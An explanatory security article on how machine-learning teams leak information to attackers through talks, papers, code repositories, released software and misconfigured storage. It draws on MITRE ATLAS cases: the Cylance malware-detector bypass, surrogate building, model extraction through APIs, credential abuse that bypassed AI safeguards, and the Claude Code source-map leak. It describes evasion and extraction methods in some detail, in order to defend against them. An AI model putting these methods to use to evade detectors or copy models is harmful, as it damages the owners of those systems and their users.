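# How machine-learning teams disclose information to attackers, and how to find and limit it

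## What can leak from a machine-learning system, and why would an attacker want it?

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour mostly from data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, face-recognition services and chatbots. Attackers may want to slip a malicious file past a detector, copy a model that was expensive to train, or learn whose medical records were used to train one. Most such attacks are easier with some knowledge of the target, and much of that knowledge comes from the people who built it. Engineers give talks, companies file patents and publish code, and every answer from a running service reveals some information about it. A *disclosure channel* is any route by which information about a model, its data or its infrastructure reaches people outside the team.

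*Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that attacks often begin with reconnaissance and that publishing too much detail about a model's performance, architecture or training data can help an attacker prepare. The NCSC also accepts that openness benefits the whole field. Machine learning grew out of a research culture that shares its results, so details of many models now in use are already public. A team therefore cannot sensibly aim to disclose nothing, but it can find out what it discloses and how an outsider could use it.

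### From data to API

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages. It starts by collecting data: old support conversations, product leaflets and perhaps sample answers that staff wrote for the chatbot. Engineers remove names and duplicates, put everything into one format and save the result. This stage leaves behind a dataset, the scripts that cleaned it and usually notes on where the data came from. Each of these is an *artifact*, the general word for a file produced while building a machine-learning system.

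Language models work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens* and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark.

Few teams train a language model from scratch. The bank picks a *base model*, which another organisation has trained, and trains it further on mortgage material, a step called fine-tuning. The base model has an *architecture*, which is the plan of its calculation: how many layers it has, how they connect, and how long the lists of numbers passed between them are. The *weights* are the numbers that the layers use in the calculation, and training sets their values. A large model has billions of them. The architecture and weights together determine what the model does, so anyone who has both can run the model on their own machine.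 Training also produces configuration files, logs, test results and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

Engineers then package the weights, configuration and tokenizer into model files. They often put these files in a container image, a snapshot of a complete software environment that another computer can run. If the model runs inside a phone app, everyone who installs the app gets the model file. The package sometimes also includes a *secret*, which is a password, access token or API key that the software needs to reach another service.

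The bank then runs its model on a server behind an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed way for other programs to send a request and get an answer. The customer's question does not reach the model alone. The bank's software places a *system prompt* in front of it, a text of instructions that might confine the chatbot to mortgages and forbid it to promise a rate. The model processes the whole text and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score for how well it would fit next. This score is the token's *logit*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into *probabilities* that add up to one:

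p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

An API often returns more than the answer. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities just described. Many report token counts for billing. A failed request produces an error message, and every response takes a measurable amount of time.

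### From closed box to open box

The NCSC places an attacker's knowledge of a model on a scale from *closed box* to *open box*. In the closed-box case, the attacker can send queries and see the model's decisions but knows nothing else about the model. In the open-box case, the attacker has complete information about the architecture and the weights. Researchers also call these black box and white box.

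The two ends differ mainly in how hard an attack is. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, and can repeatedly make the most useful change, offline and unobserved. An attacker with only an API has to try different inputs and watch the results, and the owner may be monitoring the API. These attacks are generally less effective and take more queries, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE.

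Most real attackers fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single fact can move them. The NCSC gives the shape of the input data as an example. A photo-tagging service might have an error message that gives the required picture size as 224 by 224 pixels. Many well-known image classifiers take pictures of exactly that size, so the attacker can try those classifiers first and prepare test images in the form the model will receive, even though the size would not seem like a secret.

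A case in ATLAS shows that knowing which features a detector uses can help an attacker evade it. An antivirus product from the security company Kaspersky extracted features from files on the user's computer and sent them to a detector in the cloud. Researchers had only closed-box access to the detector, meaning they could submit files and see its verdicts but not how it reached them. They took apart the component on the user's computer and learned which properties of a program file the detector relied on, including its header and text strings. They then trained their own model on files the product had already judged, and altered malware until their model no longer flagged it. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector.

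The name of the base model is another fact of this kind, since an attack developed on one model may also work on others built from the same base. A leaked password does not fit on the scale because it reveals nothing about how the model works, and an attacker who has the password may not need to know that.

### What attackers do with the information

The Kaspersky case is an example of the first use, preparing an *evasion attack*, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. The researchers' own model served as a *surrogate*, a copy or approximation of the target on which an attacker can test attacks offline. (ATLAS calls this a "proxy".) Researchers did much the same to the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. They found that the filter left its scores in message headers, trained a surrogate on those scores, and used the surrogate to write malicious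 emails that the real filter rated well.

A second use is to copy the model for its own sake. *Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters, its architecture or a working imitation from its answers. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. The laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and companies routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. In September three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, they described systematic campaigns since 2024 and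 called them the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

Some attackers care more about the training data than about the model. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in that data. An attacker who already has a person's medical details could test whether a hospital trained a model on them, and so might learn that the person was a patient there. In a related attack, *model inversion*, the attacker tries to reconstruct the data.

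In the last and most direct use, the attacker finds a working secret and logs in with it. Members of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 scraped customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts for generative AI services, where the group's tools bypassed the safeguards. Such access is worth money even to an attacker with no interest in the victim. In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that criminals who ran a single Claude model on a stolen cloud account could cost the account's owner up to $46,000 a day.

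### How MITRE ATLAS classes these activities

ATLAS classifies attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at each stage, and by technique, the method used to reach it. Four techniques cover most of what an outsider does with a team's disclosures. Two of them, searching open technical databases and searching victim-owned websites, are reconnaissance. The third, acquiring public AI artifacts, is part of resource development, in which the attacker gathers materials for an attack. The fourth, exfiltration via the inference API, extracts private information by querying the running model.

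Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines *Feasible* as having worked in research, *Demonstrated* as having worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or another demonstration on a realistic system, and *Realized* as having been used by a threat actor in a real incident. The levels can change quickly because ATLAS has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The levels below are from the July 2026 version.

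| Technique in ATLAS | What the attacker does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Reads papers, preprints and technical blogs | Demonstrated |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Looks for product details and for the names and roles of staff | Demonstrated |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Downloads datasets, models, configurations and software | Realized |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Draws private information out through queries | Realized |
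| – Extract AI Model | Trains a working copy on the model's answers | Realized |
| – Infer Training Data Membership | Tests whether a record was in the training data | Feasible |
| – Invert AI Model | Reconstructs training data from confidence scores | Feasible |

Of everything in the table, copying a model through its API has the strongest evidence of real use, and the ATLAS catalogue of incidents includes the campaigns against Claude. ATLAS uses "extraction" there to mean making a functional copy, not recovering Claude's weights.

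The "Realized" rating is harder to interpret for public artifacts. The three narrower techniques under that heading, which cover datasets, models and the configuration files of AI agents, are all rated only "Demonstrated". One case that MITRE files under the broad heading involves Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. A security researcher got into a private code repository through a misconfigured server, and the entry describes what adversaries *could* have downloaded. The exposure was serious, but it is weak evidence that criminals collect artifacts to attack models.

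The reconnaissance techniques have the opposite problem. Their cases include exercises such as the bypass of the Cylance malware detector, which began with the company's own talks and patents, and searching ordinary journal and conference papers is rated only Feasible. But the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that attackers rarely do this, because reading a paper leaves no trace that the victim could find. A team that hosts a dataset on its own servers may learn who downloaded it, but it can't see who reads a preprint.

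Another ATLAS entry shows that at least some real attackers get by with trial and error, which is a reason not to give surrogates too much weight. ATLAS marks building surrogates as Demonstrated, but marks manually altering inputs as Realized. In a 2022 incident, the makers of phishing pages edited brand logos by hand, which fooled the model that looked for imitated brands, although other parts of the detection system still caught the pages.

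### Deliberate, by-product and accidental disclosure

How a fact leaked matters as much to the team as what the fact was, because what the team can do about a leak depends on how it happened.

Some disclosures are deliberate. For example, an engineer may describe a model's architecture in a conference talk because the company wants to recruit, win customers or contribute to the field. Nobody can retract a talk once the recording is online, so the team should ask beforehand how much each detail would help the audience and how much it would help an attacker. The NCSC recommends a formal review for this purpose.

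Other disclosures happen in normal operation. An API that returns a probability with each answer is working as designed, and so was the Proofpoint filter when it wrote scores into email headers. A review of publications would miss both, so the team needs to limit what the system outputs. The NCSC suggests giving each class of user only the detail that their role requires, so that an engineer who services the system sees more than a customer does. If an outsider needs the numbers, the team can round them, show them as a graph or release them more slowly. However, less detailed outputs make it harder for honest users to notice that a model is misbehaving, and some attacks need only the model's final decision, though they are harder to carry out.

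Accidental disclosures are those that nobody chose and the system did not need, such as an access key left in a public code repository. Training and good intentions prevent only some of these, so teams rely on automated scans to catch what people miss. Speed also matters, because someone may copy the key before the file is deleted. The owner can make every copy useless by cancelling the key, but has no similar way to disable copies of leaked model weights.

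The same fact can leak in all three ways. The bank's engineers might name their base model in a talk, ship its name in a configuration file inside the bank's app, and leave it in a training log on an open server. Cutting the slide from the talk would not hide the name unless the team also dealt with the app and the log.

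## What do talks, papers, patents and marketing give away?

Besides giving talks, companies deliberately publish details of their models in patents, research papers and technical blogs. To get exclusive rights to an invention, a company must describe it in a patent well enough for a specialist to build it. Research papers tend to give even more detail, because other scientists need it to reproduce the work. MITRE considers technical blogs more practical than papers for an attacker, since they may name the frameworks a team uses and mention how its API works. Anyone can search for all of these publications by company or employee.

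Most of the information that talks, papers, patents and marketing give away is harmless on its own. Published material played a fairly small part in the best-documented case where it helped someone defeat a machine-learning product.

### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any malicious program past the product. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), is detailed enough to show where the company got each piece of information it used.

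The researchers first turned on the product's verbose logging, which records its activity in more detail, and gave the product a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, with one byte changed. The log showed a score of -852. They tried other files and worked out that scores ran from -1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. With these scores, they could measure whether any change to a file brought it closer to passing, which they could not have learned from a plain "blocked" message.

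Next the researchers took the program apart. Cylance had obfuscated the code, making it deliberately hard to read, but they could still follow its structure. The talks and patents helped. One of them described the engine as an "ensemble", a group of models that work together, and the researchers found a piece of code called EnsembleReader, which loaded the model from a file inside the product. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the product had to decrypt it on every customer's computer, so the code also contained the decryption method and the key.

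At first they did not need the key, because another component contained a function for scoring files. They wrote a small program that called it directly. The program gave the altered Mimikatz a score of -0.852764, which matched the one in the log apart from the scale. They could now test as many files as they liked and follow the calculation step by step.

The product first turned each file into a list of 7,000 numbers, its features. Some were simple, such as the number of sections in the file, and others took more work to compute. Three matrices (grids of numbers from the trained model) then reduced the list to 256 numbers, to another 256, and finally to one. Written out, with x for the feature list, A, B and C for the matrices, and f for a function that squeezes values into a fixed range, the calculation was roughly:

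score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x)))

A second mechanism could overrule this score. It compared the file with a few dozen stored profiles of program families that Cylance wanted to always allow or always block. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added these exceptions to correct mistakes by the main model.

Imitating an allowed program closely enough to match its profile looked impractical, because the comparison used thousands of features. But the profiles had names, and one was named after an online game, which the researchers later revealed to be Rocket League. They thought the product might once have blocked the game by mistake, and that Cylance might then have retrained the model, leaving it biased towards anything that resembled the game. They also noticed that many features depended only on the strings (pieces of text) in a file, which are easy to add without affecting how a program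 runs. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and appended them to Mimikatz, which raised its score from -852 to +999.

The published material gave the researchers a general picture of the engine and a word that matched a name in the code, which probably saved them time. But they got the scores, the scoring function, the handling of strings and the list of exceptions from software that any customer could install. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists only one of the case's six steps as reconnaissance. The bypass would probably still have worked if Cylance's staff had never given a talk. Removing the exact scores from the log, or the readable names from the list of exceptions, would have hindered the researchers more.

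### How well the bypass worked

The ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, as listed by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, all got past the product. Published success rates differ for a larger set of 384 malicious files. Skylight Cyber reports 88.54% (340 files) after appending the strings several times to each file. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* gives "over 83%", which may be the result with a single copy of the strings. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported rate of about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. The center, which publishes notes on software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate because it only required adding text to a file.

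Three days after the announcement, BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass". The company said that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that the product had other defences, such as control over scripts. "Universal" was too strong a word for a method that failed on at least a tenth of the files, but the researchers had also run their altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

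BlackBerry made three changes, none of which depended on secrecy. It added tampering checks to the part of the product that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published strings, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised developers to keep using traditional detection methods alongside machine learning and to test their models with public attack toolkits.

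The most damaging talk in this case may have been the researchers' own. In July they withheld the name of the game and the list of strings. In September they published both after presenting at a security conference in Sydney, although they said the bypass still worked on the home edition of the product. Cylance had told them it had fixed the business edition, but they had no copy to test.

### Rebuilding GPT-2 from its description

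In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The company feared that people would use it to write fake news and spam and to impersonate others, according to AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities. OpenAI still published smaller versions and a technical description.

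In August of that year, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released their own version of the withheld model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that this cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

The students pieced the recipe together from several public sources. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so the students collected such links from a public archive of Reddit posts. They used the tokenizer that OpenAI had released with its smaller models. For the training code, they adapted Grover, a similar model from another research group, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text, and the students tried to reach the GPT-2 researchers but failed, so they chose their own method for removing duplicates and dropped documents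 shorter than 128 tokens. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was still close to the original's on most test datasets.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had already done something similar that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates that it took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in cloud costs, on top of computing time donated by Google. Leahy also had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper, including how the learning rate changed during training and how OpenAI had joined separate texts.

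Each project produced a new model of the same design but did not recover OpenAI's weights. An attacker could use such a model as a surrogate, although it would not behave identically. But OpenAI wanted to keep people from generating convincing text, and a comparable model was good enough to generate it. The missing details made the work slower and less exact but did not prevent it. OpenAI could not have prevented it just by editing its own paper, because the Brown students took much of their code from Grover.

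According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS recommends that teams limit the technical information they release, because this makes an accurate surrogate harder to build. The advice is sensible, but the protection weakens over time. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. With newer methods, he could spend about three hours and $73 to train a model that scored higher on a set of standard tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and two students could not rebuild one of today's leading models from a paper. Still, the cost of matching any given model tends to fall, even if its maker publishes nothing more.

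### What partners reveal

A team can review its own slides, but suppliers, investors and customers who know about its work also give talks. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang talked about the computing power needed to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. AIwire (2024) reported that Huang had named GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published. AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (2024) noted only that the largest current model had 1.8 trillion parameters, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) treated the link to GPT-4 as likely but unconfirmed.

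Nvidia kept using the figure. That August, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a slide deck about the company's new chips, charted model sizes from older models through GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to "GPT-MoE-1.8T". The same label appears on NVIDIA's technical blog. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parts, called experts, for each token. Another slide spread the experts over 16 chips, which would mean there were at least 16. If the label did refer to GPT-4, the slides gave away the model's size, its general design and a lower limit on the number of experts.

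The slides don't mention OpenAI or GPT-4, and Nvidia could have made up a typical large model for its tests. Even so, researchers have adopted the number. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, simply uses 1.8 trillion parameters as the size of GPT-4.

Two papers from Microsoft are much weaker evidence than they look. One of them, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), compared the researchers' own small code-writing model with others and listed ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters. The number came from a news article published before OpenAI offered that version of the model to developers, but readers could easily take it for inside knowledge because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The researchers later withdrew the paper, saying that they had no direct knowledge of the number and calling it "inappropriately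 sourced conjecture".

A year later, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models find errors in medical notes. It listed GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at 200 billion, OpenAI's o1-preview at 300 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion. The researchers write that they took these sizes only from public articles and cannot vouch for them.

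The figures also conflict. Ben Abacha and colleagues put ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters, almost nine times the number in the withdrawn paper. Erdil estimated about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice Ben Abacha and colleagues' figure. Those two sources agree on GPT-4o, but a 2026 paper that estimated model sizes from how many facts the models knew put it at 720 billion. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* questions that paper's method. A company in OpenAI's position can't correct a wrong number without giving the right one.

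A partner can also reveal information by accident. At Microsoft's Build conference in 2025, protesters interrupted a talk by Neta Haiby, the company's head of AI security. After they left, Haiby switched to the messaging program Teams while still sharing the screen, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Head of AI Security Accidentally Reveals Walmart's Private AI Plans*. The audience saw private messages about Walmart, a Microsoft customer. DevX's *Walmart AI plans leaked at Microsoft conference* reports that the messages named the Microsoft security products Walmart planned to use. They also included a comment that MyAssistant, a Walmart tool built on language models in Microsoft's cloud, needed more safeguards.

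The remark about safeguards was probably more useful to an attacker than a parameter count would have been, because it pointed to a particular tool that might be weak. The product names could also make a fake supplier email more convincing. Walmart had no chance to prevent the slip, but a customer can ask its suppliers to keep unresolved weaknesses out of general chat channels and require them to get approval before describing its systems in public.

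### Job advertisements, case studies and screenshots

Suppose the bank from the earlier example advertises for an engineer who has fine-tuned a particular open model and run a particular database. A reader can guess what the chatbot runs on. The guess may be wrong, since an advertisement can describe next year's plans or a manager's wish list, but an attacker can test it with little effort. A supplier's case study is often more reliable, because it names both the customer and the product, and the customer has usually approved the text. Screenshots in talks can show details the speaker didn't mean to include, such as a web address or a file path.

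All this is inferred from what such documents contain. It is hard to find documented attacks on machine-learning systems that began with a job advertisement or a case study.

The evidence that real attackers use talks and papers is thin too. Researchers carried out both the Cylance bypass and the GPT-2 replication. MITRE's ratings indicate no confirmed real-world case of attackers searching preprints or technical blogs. The coverage of the Walmart messages describes an embarrassment but no resulting attack. Some attackers may well read such material unnoticed. That isn't a good reason to stop giving talks, but it does justify an hour's check beforehand, because the audience would not miss most of the risky details.

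### What to check before a talk or paper

The table lists the details most worth checking. It also applies to blog posts, patent applications and suppliers' case studies.

| Detail | How it could help an attacker | What to present instead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact base model and version | The attacker can download the same model and prepare attacks on it | The type and rough size of the model, unless its licence requires the name |
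| Preprocessing | If a filter reads only the first 512 tokens, harmful text can go after them | The purpose of each step, without sizes or cut-offs |
| Thresholds | The attacker knows how far a score has to move | A performance curve without the setting in use marked on it |
| Feature lists | A chart of the most important features shows what to change first | Broad groups of features |
| Internal hostnames, file paths and account names | They point to machines and people worth attacking | A redrawn diagram with invented names |
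| Known failure cases | An unfixed failure is a ready-made attack | Failures already fixed, or the general type of failure |

Deciding what to disclose about failure cases takes the most judgement, because customers may need to know about an error that could harm them. If they do, the team can tell them directly and leave the working example out of the talk.

It also helps to ask whether the product already reveals each detail. If Cylance had cut the word "ensemble" from every slide, the researchers would still have found the ensemble in the code. When the product reveals a detail, time is better spent on the product than on editing slides.

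Reviewers of a presentation tend to skip the speaker notes and backup slides, but these often go out with the file. Presentation software may also keep the hidden part of a cropped picture, so it is safer to crop the image before inserting it. For a live demonstration, the speaker should use a separate account with no messages or notifications, and share a single window instead of the whole screen. If a fact belongs to a customer or supplier, they should approve its disclosure first. The speaker should also decide in advance which questions to decline, because it is easy to reveal in an answer something that was removed from the slides, such as a threshold.

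## What leaks through code repositories, released software and misconfigured storage?

A team that publishes code or software can easily include files that nobody meant to share. Secrets are the most dangerous of these and are also hard to take back.

### Why deleting a secret does not remove it

Suppose an engineer at the bank writes a script that downloads training data, pastes the data store's access key into it, and uploads the script to a public repository on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The next day the engineer notices the mistake, deletes the line and saves the script again. The key is gone from the current script, but Git, the program that tracks versions, stores every saved version (a *commit*) so that programmers can return to an earlier one. Anyone who downloads the repository normally gets the whole history and can search it for text that looks like a key.

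The bank can rewrite the history to remove the old commit, but copies may exist elsewhere. Another user may have made a *fork*, a linked copy of the repository under a different account, and a fork's commits can stay reachable on GitHub even after its owner deletes it. Programmers share short pieces of code as *gists*, which have their own histories and forks. When GitHub tests or builds software automatically, it keeps a *workflow log* of the job, and a badly written job may print its keys in the log.

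Machine-learning teams do much of their work in notebooks, which store code together with the output of each step. If an engineer prints the settings to check them, any access key in them appears in the output. Deleting the key from the code leaves the printed copy in place until someone clears the output or runs the step again. The outputs also often include a few rows of the training data.

Keys can also leak through employees' personal accounts. An engineer who copies a work script into a personal repository, perhaps to reuse it in a hobby project, also copies any key it contains. The company's scanner may never cover that repository.

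### How often AI companies leak secrets

The cloud security company Wiz searched all of these places, though it did not treat notebooks as a separate category. It found keys in notebook files too. Its *Exposure Report* covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) dates the study to November 2025 and names Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy as the researchers.

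The researchers assumed that ordinary scanners had already checked the companies' main repositories, so they searched further. They went through full commit histories, forks, deleted forks, workflow logs and gists. They also searched the public repositories of people who worked for each company. To find these people, they started with the members the company listed on GitHub, added likely candidates from its followers, its code contributors and related accounts on other sites, and then confirmed who belonged. Finally, they looked for types of key that many scanners miss, such as those for newer AI services.

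Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub, or roughly 30 companies. The report's opening gives the impression that the figure covers all 50 companies, but the researchers left out the few that weren't on GitHub, and SecurityWeek also describes it as a share of firms with a GitHub footprint.

The most common high-impact keys included those for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, Hugging Face, a site where teams store models and datasets, and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. One company, which Wiz does not name, had left a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Weights & Biases keys belonging to the same company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. An attacker with the Hugging Face token could have downloaded the models directly, without the surrogates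 and guesswork described earlier.

LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, leaked several keys to its own monitoring platform in program files, notebooks and settings files. Some of the keys could be used to manage the organisation's account and list its members, which would help an attacker deceive them. Wiz found an ElevenLabs key in plain text in a file that sets which outside tools an AI assistant can use. Both companies fixed the leaks promptly.

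One company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub but no public repositories, so a scan of the company's own public code would have had nothing to check. Wiz found no leak at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members, and took this as a sign that the company managed its secrets well. That company is a counterexample to Wiz's initial hypothesis that any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY" had exposed secrets.

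Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to find leaks. It sampled well-known startups, and the 65% may not hold for hospitals, banks or small teams. Wiz also doesn't say how many of the leaked keys gave access to anything important, and it accepts that a secret in an employee's own repository is less likely to do damage than one in the company's main account. Still, its examples are specific, and it names two of the companies. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no reply, so some of the keys may have kept working long after Wiz found them.

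GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-scanning software, has counted leaks across all of public GitHub since 2021. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The higher total therefore doesn't suggest that programmers are getting more careless. It includes everything the scanner detected, whether or not the key still worked. For about 46% of critical secrets, the service that issued the key offers no way to check.

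Leaks of keys for AI services grew faster than other leaks, rising by 81% to 1,275,105, or about one in 22 of all the secrets found (GitGuardian, 2026). Secrets appeared in about 3.2% of commits written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. The tool may not be the cause, since people who program with AI assistants may be less experienced or may be building the kind of software that needs many keys. GitGuardian also notes that users sometimes ignore the assistant's warnings or tell it to include a key. Instructions for connecting AI assistants to other software also contribute to leaks, since they often recommend putting credentials straight into a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in files of this type, and Wiz found the ElevenLabs key in one.

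Of the secrets that GitGuardian knew to be valid in 2022, 64% had still not been revoked in 2026. Attackers can therefore find working secrets in four-year-old commits.

### The Claude Code source map

Released software can leak much more than a key. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, sends requests to a Claude model and carries out the commands the model returns. Anthropic distributes it through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 2.1.88, released on March 31, 2026, included a 59.8-megabyte developer file called a *source map*.

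Programmers write JavaScript, or the related language TypeScript, in many files with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before release, a program called a bundler joins the files, shortens the names and removes the comments, which makes the code smaller but much harder to read. Crashes also become harder to trace, because an error report may point to the forty-thousandth character of a single line. A source map solves this problem by linking each position in the released code to the file and line it came from. It can also contain the complete text of the original files.

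The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map and posted about it by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time that day, according to VentureBeat (2026). Within hours, other people had copied about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the release and asked GitHub to take down the copies. GitHub removed a network of 8,100 repositories, and the next day Anthropic asked it to restore all but one repository and 96 forks, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). By then thousands of developers had read the code.

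Anthropic said that the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The package did not contain the model's weights either. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in much the same way in February 2025.

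Accounts differ on where the code was. Trend Micro, a security company, found the full text inside the source map, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes a map that pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both may be right, and NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* treats the archive as a second way to get the same code. If so, withdrawing the package would not have been enough, because anyone with the archive's address could still have downloaded the code.

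The cause is also in dispute. Early reports blamed a known bug in Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to bundle Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a server for developing web pages, which Claude Code does not use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, which is that Bun produces source maps by default and the package settings did not exclude the file. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated", according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*.

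Cherny's explanation is consistent with InfoQ's, since a person can forget a setting that an automated release would apply every time. Whatever the cause, someone who had listed the contents of the finished package would have seen the map, and NodeSource estimates that this takes about ten seconds.

### What the code gave away

The code described about 40 tools the model could use and the permission checks on each. It also contained the system prompts, the logic for running several agents at once, and dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One of these would let Claude Code keep working in the background while the user was away. Another feature, Undercover Mode, instructed the model not to mention internal codenames or unreleased version numbers when it contributed to public projects, but the leak exposed the same codenames.

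Some programmers thought the reaction to the leak was overblown. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the prompts were already readable in the released program, and that anyone could get the code in its shortened form. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. A company has to assume that determined people will take apart any software that runs on a customer's machine, as they did with Cylance's antivirus product.

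The objection holds for the prompts and most of the logic, but not for the comments, which a bundler normally strips out. VentureBeat reports that internal comments gave a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. No one could have worked out those figures from the shortened code. The unreleased features were probably the most valuable part for competitors, and Axios also considers the product roadmap the main new information.

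The gain for attackers is less certain. Someone who knows where a program checks for malicious instructions can look for a way around the check, and VentureBeat warned that attackers could now design code repositories to trick Claude Code into running harmful commands. That is plausible, but VentureBeat gives no example of an attack that used the leaked code. The readable source probably saved attackers some time, as it would for a researcher trying to find and report the same weaknesses.

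### Files and databases left open

Five days before the source map became public, Anthropic had closed a different leak. The company kept its website's images, documents and draft pages in a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The system didn't require a login, so anyone could find drafts that no page linked to by requesting a list of its files.

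According to Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages were available in this way. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many were unused logos and banners, but that a draft blog post discussed the cybersecurity risks of an unreleased model, Mythos, and described it as the most capable that Anthropic had trained. Other files gave details of a private retreat for chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

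Anthropic secured the files after Fortune told it about them. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems accurate for most of the files, and the leak gave attackers little they could use against a model. Attackers could have made more use of the retreat details, which would make a fake invitation to a guest more convincing.

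The two leaks also supported each other. The draft post used the codename Capybara for the new model, and the same name appeared in the source code the following week. Outsiders who might have dismissed either leak as an old plan or a discarded draft now had two independent signs that the model existed. A team that assesses each leak separately will tend to underestimate what outsiders can learn by combining them.

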